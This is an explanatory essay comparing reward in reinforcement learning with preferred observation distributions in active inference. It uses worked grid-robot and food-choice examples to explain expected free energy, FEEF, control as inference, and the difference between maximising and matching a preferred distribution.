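# Reward and preferred observations as two ways of specifying what an agent should pursue

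## Rewards, observations and goals: the background

Reinforcement learning and active inference are mathematical frameworks for agents, meaning robots, programs or animals that sense their surroundings and act on them over many steps. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, specifies what the agent should pursue with a numerical reward at each step, and the agent's task is to maximize the expected sum of these rewards. Active inference, which grew out of theoretical neuroscience, instead uses a probability distribution over the observations the agent should expect to make, and the agent acts to make its observations match that distribution. Researchers usually call this distribution the prior preference, but a plainer name is the preferred distribution, written P*(o).

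### A robot, a grid and a goal tile

An example is a robot that starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid of tiles. At each step, its possible actions are to move one tile up, down, left or right, or to stay put. One of the four corner tiles is the goal.

The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next, here the robot's tile and the corner that holds the goal. An observation is what the robot's sensors provide at each step, here its position and a floor sensor reading of green or grey. A policy determines what the robot does. In reinforcement learning it is usually a rule that picks an action for every situation, while in active inference the word often means a fixed sequence of actions, such as "up, then right".

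Suppose for now that the robot knows the goal is the top right corner. Its observations then reveal the whole state, and the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

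Let the reward be 1 for the move that enters the goal tile and 0 for every other move, with the run ending there. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the corner in two moves earns a return of 0.9, and one that takes four moves earns 0.9³, or about 0.73. A state's value under a given policy is the expected return from that state. Bellman's equation defines the best achievable value recursively, as the reward for the best action now plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. Many reinforcement learning algorithms solve or approximate this equation.

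The discount factor γ is part of the goal, and someone has to choose it. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares three values of γ on a one-dimensional grid with a single rewarded tile, using the same reward function each time. At γ = 0, only the move that enters the goal has any value, so an agent two tiles away has no basis for choosing a direction. At γ = 1, every move has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so it has no reason to prefer the shortest path. At γ = 0.9, the agent takes the shortest path.

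Textbooks differ on where the reward comes from. In Murphy's general picture, the agent computes it internally by comparing its state with its goal, although in the standard MDP the environment sends it. Sutton and Barto, in the lecture slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, place the computation of reward in the environment because the agent cannot change it at will. This difference becomes a dispute later, because proponents of active inference insist that what counts as rewarding is a fact about the creature, not its surroundings.

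### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits the statement to Sutton and to Michael Littman, who took it up in 2017. The second edition of the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), contains a nearly identical version.

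The signal in the claim is a scalar, meaning a single number. If the robot should reach the goal and also spare its battery, the designer has to decide how much each aim counts relative to the other, for instance by subtracting 0.01 from the reward for every move. The claim concerns the expected sum of this signal, so the robot ranks gambles by their average total reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that an agent can "receive" the signal in two senses. The agent may be able to work out the reward from its own observations, in which case the goal is its own, or an outside observer with a goal in mind may supply it.

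Bowling and colleagues also replace the loose phrase "well thought of" with a claim one can prove or refute. In their version, the hypothesis holds if, for any preference among possible histories of observations and actions, some reward function and some discounting rank policies in the same order. Such a reward function and discounting exist only if the preferences meet certain conditions.

Sutton and Barto, who support the reward hypothesis, ask in their slides whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field's thinking. The hypothesis is best treated as a working assumption that has served engineers well.

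### When the robot cannot see the goal

Now suppose the robot knows that the goal is in one of the four corners but not which one. Its only evidence is the floor sensor, which reads green 90% of the time on the goal tile and 10% of the time on any other. The state now includes the goal's location, which the robot never observes directly, so the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the state.

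In a POMDP the agent acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Before it has moved, the robot's belief is one quarter for each corner. It then goes to the top right corner and the sensor reads green. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives

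0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75

for the top right corner and one twelfth for each of the others. The belief sums up everything in the robot's history that bears on what to do next. For four corners the arithmetic is trivial. For large problems, as Murphy notes, computing exact beliefs and the best policy is intractable, and practical systems approximate.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Its formula is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the outcomes. The robot's first belief has entropy ln 4, about 1.39. After the green reading, the entropy falls to about 0.84, and it would be zero if the robot were certain. Active inference relies heavily on interpreting entropy as average surprise. The surprise of an outcome that had probability p is −ln p, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as outcomes become rarer.

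The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q ln(Q/P)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the robot's preferred distribution over its next colour reading is 0.9 green and 0.1 grey, which is what the sensor would deliver on the goal tile. From its current belief, the robot can compute the predicted distribution Q(o|π) for any policy π. If it stays where it is, it should see green with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the divergence from the preferred distribution is about 0.15. If it crosses to another corner and reads the sensor there, the chance of green is only one in six and the divergence is about 1.49, so staying is much the better plan by this measure. The measure is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions changes the figure for staying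 to about 0.12, so anyone who builds an agent on KL divergence has to decide which distribution comes first.

### Generative models and free energy

The calculations above used a generative model, which is the agent's own probability model of how hidden states change and produce observations. For a single step, the model is P(o,s) = P(o|s)P(s), where P(o|s) is the probability of each observation in each state and P(s) is the probability of each state before the observation. The robot's model consists of the sensor's error rates, the even odds on the four corners and the effects of the robot's moves. Under this model, a green reading on a first visit to the top right corner has probability 0.3, so its surprise is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20.

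To get that 0.3 the robot summed over every possible hidden state. A creature with eyes and a body cannot do so, because the possible causes of what it senses are far too many. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have a way round this, which is to work with a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise and is much easier to compute. This is the variational free energy, which Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write in a form equivalent to

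F = Σ Q(s) [ln Q(s) − ln P(o,s)] = KL(Q(s)‖P(s|o)) − ln P(o)

Here Q(s) is whatever belief the agent currently holds about the hidden state, P(s|o) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give it, and −ln P(o) is the surprise. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so F is at least as large as the surprise, and the two are equal when the agent's belief is exactly right. If our robot sees green and stubbornly keeps its old belief of one quarter for each corner, F is about 1.75. As it revises the belief towards 0.75 for the top right, F falls to 1.20 and can fall no further. On this account perception is the lowering of free energy by changing beliefs. (The quantity borrows its name from physics, but it is a measure of information, and has nothing to do with heat or work.)

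An agent can lower it by changing its observations as well as its beliefs. In Murphy's example, an agent whose model predicts that the room will look brighter can make the prediction come true by flipping a light switch. A prediction is ordinarily a forecast, which should be revised if it is wrong. Active inference also uses predictions as preferences, which the agent keeps while it changes the world to match them. Writing Q(o|π) for forecasts and P*(o) for preferences avoids confusing the two.

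### How active inference came to do without reward

Active inference is largely the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, of University College London, and a wide circle of collaborators. It starts from a biological argument called the free energy principle. A living thing can survive in only a small share of the conditions it might encounter; a fish, for example, soon dies out of water. The distribution of states that a surviving creature occupies must therefore have low entropy. Since entropy is average surprise, the creature must on the whole be avoiding surprise. It cannot compute surprise, but it can lower its free energy by perceiving and acting.

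In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) directly challenged the use of reward. They proposed specifying good behaviour by a probability distribution over desired states, and asked whether this might be "a simpler and more flexible approach". This would now be called a preferred distribution, though it is over states of the world rather than observations. Part of the appeal was that one quantity would govern both perception and action. They also objected that Bellman's equation is hard to solve and, in its usual form, assumes that the agent has access to the hidden states, which no animal has.

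Their test case was the mountain car, a standard exercise in control. A car in a valley has to park near the top of one slope, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The experimenters expressed the goal as a narrow bell curve centred on the parking place. They first built a training version of the valley with added forces that depended on the car's position and speed, and tuned those forces until a car left to itself would end up distributed roughly according to the bell curve. They then put a naive agent in this valley with its ability to act switched off. Over 16 trials, a random push sent the car off, the added forces carried it back, and the agent learned how the car moved. Finally, they removed the forces and switched action on. The agent now expected the car to back up one slope and then climb the other, and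 it used the engine to make this happen. It still reached the goal when the experimenters added an unexpected wind.

This procedure uses no reward, and the agent solves no Bellman equation. But Friston and colleagues had already solved the hard part of the problem, finding a route that starts by going the wrong way, when they set up the training valley. They concede that one could say they had done all the hard work themselves, and add that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". They had also given the agent the correct form of the equations of motion, so it only had to learn the parameters. The experiment shows that an agent can pursue a goal it holds as an expectation, but it is weak evidence that stating the goal this way is simpler.

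An obvious objection is that a creature trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Friston and colleagues reply that creatures do this when they go to bed, but they can't stay because thirst and low blood sugar are surprising too. This reply works only if the creature's model already treats being fed and hydrated as normal, which means the preference was built into the model.

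Three years later, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, restated the idea in terms of MDPs and POMDPs. They argued that prior beliefs about which states will follow which can specify any optimal policy, and that those beliefs can absorb cost functions (rewards with the sign reversed). The agent expects to follow a low-cost path and acts to make its observations match that expectation. Their tone was softer than before, and they said they aimed to accommodate optimal control within a larger framework, not to offer a rival to it. In the version that Sajid and colleagues present, now the usual one for problems with discrete steps, the agent chooses among policies by minimising an expected free energy, which combines how well the predicted observations fit the preferred ones with how much the agent stands to learn. This version treats any reward as another observation, which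 the agent may or may not prefer.

### Is reward a circular idea?

The technical work responds to a philosophical complaint that explaining behaviour by value or reward is circular. In the 2012 paper, Friston and colleagues call it a tautology to say that optimal behaviour maximises value, because value is whatever function optimal behaviour maximises. Sajid and colleagues make the same complaint about reward. A reward is by definition an outcome that reinforces behaviour, so "rewards reinforce behaviors that secure rewards". In their example, one can say that a person goes to a café because coffee is rewarding, but this explains nothing if the only evidence that coffee is rewarding is that the person goes out for it.

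This is a fair point against some uses of the idea. If a psychologist infers a reward function from an animal's behaviour and then cites that function as the cause of the behaviour, the explanation is circular unless the function also predicts something new. In engineering, however, the reward is a specification, so it can't be circular. The designer of the grid robot writes down "1 for entering the goal tile" before the robot has done anything, and the robot may well fail to collect it.

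Active inference faces the same charge. In the 2009 paper, a type of creature exists because its states have low entropy, and its states have low entropy because it exists. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, describe the principle as almost tautological and say that, as a mathematical statement, it is not falsifiable. Their defence, which could also be made for reward, is that the principle is a general description, like the principle of least action in physics, and becomes a testable theory only once someone chooses a particular generative model.

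The 2012 paper addresses this circularity with an account of where preferences come from. Slower processes shape the prior beliefs that govern faster ones. Learning shapes what the agent expects from moment to moment, and natural selection shapes what it can learn. This is a reasonable answer for animals, but it gives no reason to specify preferences as distributions rather than as numbers, since natural selection could just as well have shaped a reward function.

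The circularity charge therefore does not settle much about how to specify a goal, and the practical claims need their own support. Sajid and colleagues argue that good reward functions are hard to write, that agents learn bad behaviour from poor ones, and that active inference bypasses the problem by replacing reward with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. They also allow that one could read a reward function as the logarithm of a preference, or the reverse, which makes it less clear what the replacement gains. The remaining questions are whether a preferred distribution can do everything that reward does and whether it makes goals any easier to specify.

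## How a preferred distribution over observations guides action

An active inference agent uses its preferred distribution over observations, P*(o), to choose its actions. It lists the policies it could follow, predicts what it would observe under each, and scores the predictions partly by how well they fit P*(o). It then converts the scores into probabilities of choosing each policy, takes one action, makes a new observation, updates its beliefs and repeats the process.

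### Predicting, scoring and choosing

The grid robot that does not know which corner holds the goal has read green once in the top right corner, so it gives that corner a probability of 0.75. It now compares two policies: stay and read the floor again, or cross to another corner and read the floor there.

To predict its next reading, the robot first uses its model of movement to work out Q(s|π), the distribution over states it would be in. It then applies the error rates of its sensor, summing over the hidden states:

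Q(o|π) = Σ P(o|s) Q(s|π)

As before, this gives a 0.7 chance of green if the robot stays and a one-in-six chance if it crosses. For a longer policy, the robot repeats the calculation at every step and adds up the scores.

The usual score is the expected free energy, or EFE, and lower is better. By the formula derived below, staying scores 0.48 and crossing scores 1.81. A function called the softmax then converts scores into probabilities:

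P(π) = exp(−EFE(π)/β) / Σ exp(−EFE(π′)/β)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the policies the agent is considering, so the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature β sets how random the choice is. The robot stays with probability 79% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 0.25. In the version that Sajid and colleagues present, the agent also infers β, so the designer doesn't have to tune it.

The softmax with β = 1 is exactly the set of policy probabilities q(π) that minimises the average EFE minus the entropy of q. Minimising the average EFE alone would put all the probability on the best policy, and the entropy term spreads it out. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, derive a fuller version of this objective with two extra penalties, one for plans the agent thought unlikely beforehand and one for how far a plan moves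 its beliefs. In practice, agents often choose actions without randomness. Theirs take the most probable next action, while those of Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, take the first action of the most probable policy.

A bigger practical problem is the number of policies. The robot has five actions, so there are 25 policies of two steps and nearly 9.8 million of ten. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, note that the computation needed to score them all grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so agents have to search selectively. Tschantz and colleagues looked 30 steps ahead by sampling 700 candidate action sequences, keeping the best 70, drawing new candidates similar to those, and repeating this for seven rounds.

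An agent that chooses among fixed sequences of actions also cannot plan to adapt its later moves to what happens, and more computing power does not remove this weakness. Nuijten and colleagues demonstrated this with a task called the Reactivity Maze. The agent could earn a reward of 1 by reaching the correct one of two goals, or settle for a safe exit worth 0.33. It could learn which goal was correct by visiting a cue, but on leaving the cue it landed in a random place, and its best next move depended on where it landed. Every fixed sequence that included the cue therefore looked poor, because it committed the agent to later moves in advance. An agent that scored fixed sequences by EFE visited the cue in only 66% of 200 episodes and reached the correct goal in 61%. An agent that planned a separate action for each state it might be in succeeded every time. Active inference can also plan this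 way, as reinforcement learning usually does, but its textbook form does not.

### Two forms of expected free energy

EFE starts from a joint distribution that combines the observations the agent wants with the hidden states that would lie behind them:

P̃(o,s) = P*(o) Q(s|o,π)

Q(s|o,π) is the belief the agent would hold about the state if it followed policy π and then observed o. The tilde marks a distribution that contains preferences. The definition of EFE, for a single future step, is

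EFE(π) = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P̃(o,s)]

where E is the average over the states and observations that the agent predicts under π. Substituting the first equation into the second and collecting terms gives

EFE(π) = −E[ln P*(o)] − E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π)]

The first average is the expected log preference, which is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second is the information gain, which is the KL divergence from the agent's belief before an observation to its belief after it, averaged over the observations it might make. Both have minus signs in the EFE, so an agent that minimises EFE seeks preferred observations and informative ones. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* calls information gain about hidden states "salience" and information gain about the parameters of the agent's own model "novelty".

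Bayes' rule leads to the other form. It implies that

Q(s|o,π) / Q(s|π) = P(o|s) / Q(o|π)

so the information gain also equals E[ln P(o|s)] − E[ln Q(o|π)]. Putting this into the previous formula and regrouping gives

EFE(π) = E[ln Q(o|π) − ln P*(o)] − E[ln P(o|s)]

The first average is now KL(Q(o|π)‖P*(o)), the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. Researchers call it the risk. The remaining term is the ambiguity, which is the entropy of the observations that each hidden state produces, averaged over the states the agent expects to be in. It is zero if every state produces one definite observation, and large if the sensors are noisy. So

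EFE = −(expected log preference + information gain) = risk + ambiguity

The two forms give the same number for every policy. The robot's sensor is wrong 10% of the time on every tile, so the ambiguity is 0.33 whatever the robot does. Adding it to the risks of 0.15 and 1.49 gives the scores of 0.48 and 1.81. When the observation reveals the state exactly, the ambiguity is zero and the score is just the risk. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) points out that minimising this risk is KL control, an existing method in control engineering.

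Expected free energy is less closely related to variational free energy than its name suggests. Friston and colleagues draw an analogy between the terms of the two quantities, but they also say that variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, while expected free energy is not a bound.

### A choice between two sources of food

Suppose an agent wants food, with P*(food) = 0.9 and P*(no food) = 0.1. It can take action A or action B, and each yields food half the time. A hidden state has two equally likely values. Action A yields food if the state has one value and no food if it has the other, so the agent can infer the state from the outcome. Action B yields food at random, regardless of the state, so the agent learns nothing about the state from the outcome.

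The expected log preference is 0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1 = −1.204 for both actions. Seeing the outcome of A moves the agent from even odds to certainty, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693. The other rows of the table follow from the formulas above.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log preference | −1.204 | −1.204 |
| Information gain | 0.693 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.693 |
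| Expected free energy | 0.511 | 1.204 |

With β = 1, the softmax weights are exp(−0.511) = 0.6 for A and exp(−1.204) = 0.3 for B, so the agent chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. A yields no more food than B, and its only advantage is the information it provides.

### The free energy of the expected future

Active inference theorists often argue that an agent must expect itself to minimise free energy in the future, because otherwise it would not be a free-energy-minimising agent. Sajid and colleagues concede that this argument does not settle which formula to use for future free energy. Tschantz and colleagues introduced a rival to EFE and used it in their experiments, and Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, later compared the two scores. The idea behind the rival is that an agent should make the future it predicts match the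 future it wants. The free energy of the expected future, or FEEF, is the KL divergence between the two:

FEEF(π) = KL(Q(o,s|π)‖P̃(o,s)) = E[ln Q(o,s|π) − ln P̃(o,s)]

The only change from EFE is that Q(o,s|π) takes the place of Q(s|π). Writing Q(o,s|π) as P(o|s)Q(s|π) splits the score into two parts:

FEEF(π) = E[KL(P(o|s)‖P*(o))] − information gain

Tschantz and colleagues derive this form in their appendix, but the corresponding equation in their main text has both signs reversed. An agent that followed that equation would avoid information and seek futures unlike the ones it prefers.

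Writing Q(o,s|π) as Q(o|π)Q(s|o,π) instead gives a simpler result. The factor Q(s|o,π) also appears in P̃(o,s), so it cancels, leaving

FEEF(π) = KL(Q(o|π)‖P*(o))

which is the risk term alone. The cancellation requires exact posteriors, meaning that the belief about states inside P̃ is the one Bayes' rule gives. If the two beliefs differ, FEEF exceeds the risk by the average divergence between them, so it is an upper bound on the risk. With exact posteriors, FEEF is simply EFE without the ambiguity.

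In the food example, FEEF is therefore 0.511 for both actions, and the softmax gives each a probability of one half. In the two-part formula, action A's first term is 1.204, and subtracting 0.693 for information leaves 0.511. Action B's first term is already 0.511, with nothing to subtract for information. Other things being equal, a KL divergence from the preferred distribution falls as the predicted observations become more spread out, whether the spread comes from an informative outcome or from noise.

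Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley conclude that agents minimising FEEF must explore in the same way as agents minimising EFE, because both formulas contain the same information term. The food example is a counterexample, since one agent favours A by two to one and the other has no preference. They acknowledge that FEEF pushes agents towards states with less certain observations, and they count this as an extra exploratory drive. In the food example, that drive makes noise as attractive as information. Sajid and colleagues keep the ambiguity term for this reason, saying they want to describe curious agents. They also claim that the alternative produces agents that do not seek information, which is too strong, because the ambiguity is zero and the two scores agree if every state produces a definite observation.

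The two scores also treat a preference for food with probability 0.9 differently. Suppose action C always yields food and action D yields it nine times in ten by pure chance. EFE is 0.105 for C and 0.325 for D, so an agent minimising EFE chooses C. FEEF is 0.105 for C and zero for D, so an agent minimising FEEF chooses D, even though it sometimes yields no food, because its outcomes match the preferred distribution. A designer who sets the preferred probability to 0.9 therefore needs to know which score the agent will use.

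FEEF has one clear theoretical advantage over EFE. Once the observation is known, FEEF becomes the ordinary variational free energy, so the same quantity can govern perception and planning. EFE does not become the variational free energy, so an agent that plans with it needs a separate objective for perception.

### Preferences, forecasts and biased models

Papers on active inference often use P(o) for both what the agent expects to observe and what it prefers to observe. Champion and colleagues warn that this double meaning hides mistakes. They call the distribution for predictions the "forecast" distribution and the one for preferences the "target" distribution.

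The grid robot's beliefs come out wrong if the preferred probability of an observation is used in place of its forecast probability. On its first visit to the top right corner, the robot forecasts green with probability 0.3. When green appears, Bayes' rule divides by this number, which gives a belief of 0.75 that the corner is the goal. If a programmer uses the preferred probability of 0.9 instead, the belief comes out as 0.25, with about 0.03 for each of the other corners. These numbers add up to a third instead of 1, so they are not a probability distribution.

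A preferred distribution does not by itself bias an agent's model of the world. The robot can give green a probability of 0.9 in its preferred distribution, correctly forecast green with probability one in six, and go elsewhere as a result. If its model were biased, it would believe, because it wanted to see green, that its tile was the goal or that its sensor was more likely to read green than it really was.

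Tschantz and colleagues call the joint distribution P̃(o,s) a biased generative model. In their version, the bias is only in the distribution over observations, which favors those the agent prefers, and the agent's belief about which state produced each observation is the ordinary one.

Champion and colleagues show that if P̃ must combine the agent's real sensor model with preferences over states, some preferences over observations become impossible. The robot's sensor reads green at most 90% of the time, even on the goal tile. If the robot preferred to see green 95% of the time, the preferred probability of being on the goal tile would have to be about 1.06 and that of being elsewhere about −0.06. In their example, with a sensor that is right 60% of the time and a preference of 0.8 for one reading, the required state probabilities are 2 and −1.

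The two forms of EFE are equal for any P*(o), whether or not it meets this requirement. But the literature also uses two other formulas for EFE, and Champion and colleagues could derive all four from one definition only by accepting the limit on preferences. Treating the preferred distribution as a scoring target separate from the model avoids this limit.

### Control as inference

Researchers in reinforcement learning have their own way of turning action into inference, called control as inference. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, set the two side by side. In control as inference, the agent has an ordinary model of the world with no goals in it. The designer then adds a variable Oₜ for each step, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal", and ties its probability to the reward:

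P(Oₜ = 1 | s,a) = exp(r(s,a))

The logarithm of the probability that a step is optimal equals the reward for that step. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, rewards must be zero or below, which the designer can arrange by subtracting a constant. The agent assumes that every step will be optimal and infers its actions from that assumption, so actions that lead to high rewards come out as probable.

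Assuming success in this way can make an agent recklessly optimistic. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, and a gamble has a reward of 0 or −10 with equal chances. The gamble's expected reward is −5, which is much worse. But the probability of optimality is exp(−1), or about 0.37, for the safe action and about 0.50 for the gamble. If the two actions were equally likely beforehand, the gamble's probability rises to 58% under Bayes' rule, because the agent in effect infers from the assumed success that the gamble paid off.

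The standard remedy is to stop the agent from revising its beliefs about what follows from each action. The agent can then make success more likely only by acting, and its scores become expected rewards. In the example, a softmax over −1 and −5 gives the gamble a probability of about 2%.

Nuijten and colleagues tested a correction for this optimism in a small grid world. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, but could see only the three-by-three block of squares around it. It succeeded in 4% of 100 episodes without the correction and 89% with it. The researchers attribute the failures to the agent's inability to coordinate the sequence of steps. Adding a drive for information to the corrected version did not change the success rate, because the agent came across the key and the door while moving around.

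Control as inference and active inference also explore differently. A control-as-inference agent scores higher for varying its actions at random, whereas EFE favours actions that are expected to yield information. Millidge and colleagues also say that control as inference penalises ambiguous observations and active inference does not. This difference depends on how one writes EFE. They use the form with an information gain term, in which ambiguity does not appear separately, but EFE also equals risk plus ambiguity. In the food example, ambiguity accounts for the entire difference between A and B.

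### Does a biased model cost the agent anything?

The main disagreement is over where to encode value. Millidge and colleagues object that active inference contaminates an accurate model of the world with goals and so loses a degree of freedom. A control-as-inference agent has one function for how states produce observations, P(o|s), and another for how good states and actions are, so the designer can change either without changing the other. If a single model represents both, changing the goal may also change what the agent believes.

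They support this by constructing a variant of active inference that puts the preference inside the sensor model. Its objective is identical to that of a control-as-inference agent that can see the state directly. As they put it, value has "hijacked" the observations, which can no longer serve as evidence about hidden states.

Suppose the grid robot's designer can express the goal only by altering the sensor model, and sets the probability of green to 99% on every tile. A green reading is then equally likely in all four corners, so the robot's belief stays at one quarter for each. Its goal is now green, but it cannot learn where to find it. Planning also suffers, because the robot's only model predicts success for bad policies as well as good ones.

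The reply is that the preferred distribution does not have to be part of the model the agent uses to understand the world. In every calculation above, the forecasts and the beliefs about states came from an accurate model, and the agent used P*(o) only to score policies. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who also helped write the paper that raised the objection, describe the same separation in FEEF, where the agent learns one accurate model from experience and makes a temporary, biased copy of it for planning. They add that a plain distribution over desired states and observations could replace the copy.

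*Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Adamiat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates an agent's preferences from its model of the world. It presents a controller for the mountain car built from simulated spiking neurons. The controller's model multiplies an ordinary account of how the car moves and what the agent observes by an extra factor for preferred future observations. The paper describes active inference as a form of control as inference, which leaves little of the original contrast between reward and preferred observations.

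Nuijten and colleagues likewise keep the predictive model intact and multiply it by a separate preference. They then add factors they call epistemic priors. One favours plans that could lead to many different states, another favours states with unambiguous observations, and a third favours observations that would help the agent learn its model's parameters. They prove that minimising ordinary variational free energy on this enlarged model amounts to minimising EFE plus a penalty for changing beliefs. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) uses the same strategy and adds a factor that favours learning how states change. These priors are unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still forming.

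Separating the preference keeps it from distorting the agent's beliefs about the present, because the extra factor applies only to future steps. The agent can still be too optimistic about the future. In the grid world, the agent that succeeded in 4% of episodes had an intact model and a separate preference, but still needed the correction.

The reply therefore answers the objection as a general claim about active inference, but it requires dropping the idea that prediction and preference are the same thing, which was part of the theory's original appeal. The objection does apply to some versions. In the 2009 mountain car experiment, the agent kept expecting the motion it had learned in the training valley, so its goal was a false belief about the physics of the real valley.

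## Whether a preferred distribution is a reward under another name

Once an agent's preferences are separate from its model of the world, the preferred distribution only scores outcomes, as a reward does. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) still describes active inference as an alternative to reinforcement learning that works "without explicit rewards or value functions". A sceptic would reply that the logarithms of the preferred probabilities are rewards.

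### The argument that only the notation has changed

Anyone with a reward function R can turn it into a preferred distribution:

P*(o) = exp(λR(o)) / Σ exp(λR(o′))

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all outcomes o′ makes the values add up to 1. The precision λ > 0 sets how sharply the distribution favours outcomes with higher reward. Suppose an agent can end up in one of two rooms, the first with a reward of ln 4 (about 1.39) and the second with a reward of 0. With λ = 1, the exponentials are 4 and 1, so P* = (0.8, 0.2).

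Setting R(o) = ln P*(o) converts a preferred distribution back into a reward. For the two rooms, this gives −0.22 and −1.61. Both are lower than the original rewards by ln 5, so the gap between them is still 1.39. Over a fixed number of steps, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

The argument therefore concludes that R and P* express the same goal. Proponents of active inference accept much of it. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) say in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that log priors can be interpreted as reward functions and vice versa, and Sajid and colleagues call the contrast "in one sense" a false distinction.

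The conversion has three complications, all of which a careful designer can work around. The constant matters if the agent can end the run early. An agent in the first room earns 1.39 at every step with the original rewards and should stay as long as it can, but with the converted rewards it loses 0.22 at every step and should leave at once. A probability of zero becomes a reward of minus infinity, which no other reward can make up for. And if there are infinitely many outcomes, the sum in the denominator may be infinite.

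The serious gap in the argument is an unstated assumption that an active inference agent uses its log preferences in the same way that a reward-maximising agent uses its rewards. This is true if the active inference agent maximises its expected log preference, because E[ln P*(o)] equals λE[R(o)] minus a constant. But active inference agents usually minimise expected free energy, which contains a KL divergence.

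### Maximising and matching

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, compare two ways an agent could pursue a preferred distribution. It could maximise the expected log preference, or it could minimise the divergence between the distribution it predicts and the one it prefers. An agent that does the former is a maximiser, and one that does the latter is a matcher. Writing out the divergence shows how they differ:

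KL(Q(o|π)‖P*(o)) = −E[ln P*(o)] − H[Q(o|π)]

H is the entropy of the agent's predicted observations. The matcher therefore pursues preferred outcomes, as the maximiser does, but also favours a wider spread of outcomes.

Suppose the agent in the two-room example can choose any probability of ending up in the first room, with P* = (0.8, 0.2).

| Chance of the first room | Expected log preference | Entropy | KL divergence |
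|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 80% | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| 0% | −1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |

The maximiser chooses 100%, since moving probability to the first room always raises its score. The matcher chooses 80%, where the divergence is zero. The matcher is also indifferent between being certain of the first room and a coin toss between the two, whereas an agent whose reward is ln P* would prefer the certainty.

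Millidge and colleagues demonstrate the same thing with a preferred distribution made of two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4. When they fitted a predicted distribution by maximising expected log preference, it collapsed to a narrow spike at the highest point. When they minimised the divergence, it reproduced both curves almost exactly. (Their formula for turning rewards into preferences has a stray minus sign, which would make the worst outcome the most preferred. Their text describes the conversion correctly.)

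The precision λ controls how much the difference matters. Substituting P* ∝ exp(λR) into the divergence shows that a matcher maximises

E[R(o)] + H[Q(o|π)]/λ

Raising λ from 1 to 3 in the two-room example changes the exponentials from 4 and 1 to 64 and 1. The target and the matcher's best mix both move from 80/20 to about 98.5/1.5. As λ grows further, the matcher's choice approaches the maximiser's.

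Multiplying every reward by a positive λ does not change a reward maximiser's best policy. Unlike an ordinary reward function, a preferred distribution therefore specifies how to trade off better outcomes against more varied ones. A designer who writes down P* sets this trade-off, perhaps without meaning to.

An agent that favours spread can also prefer plans simply because it doesn't know where they lead. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) reports this in a small grid world, where some plans that missed the goal scored better than plans that reached it. As a rough illustration, suppose the preferred distribution puts 0.92 on the goal tile and 0.01 on each of the other eight. On a familiar four-step route, the agent knows that its first three tiles are not the goal, so each has a divergence of 4.61, and the total on reaching the goal is about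 13.9. A plan that could leave the agent on any tile with equal probability has a divergence of 1.91 at each step, or 7.6 in total. The second plan therefore scores better on this term, though other terms in the agent's calculations may offset the difference.

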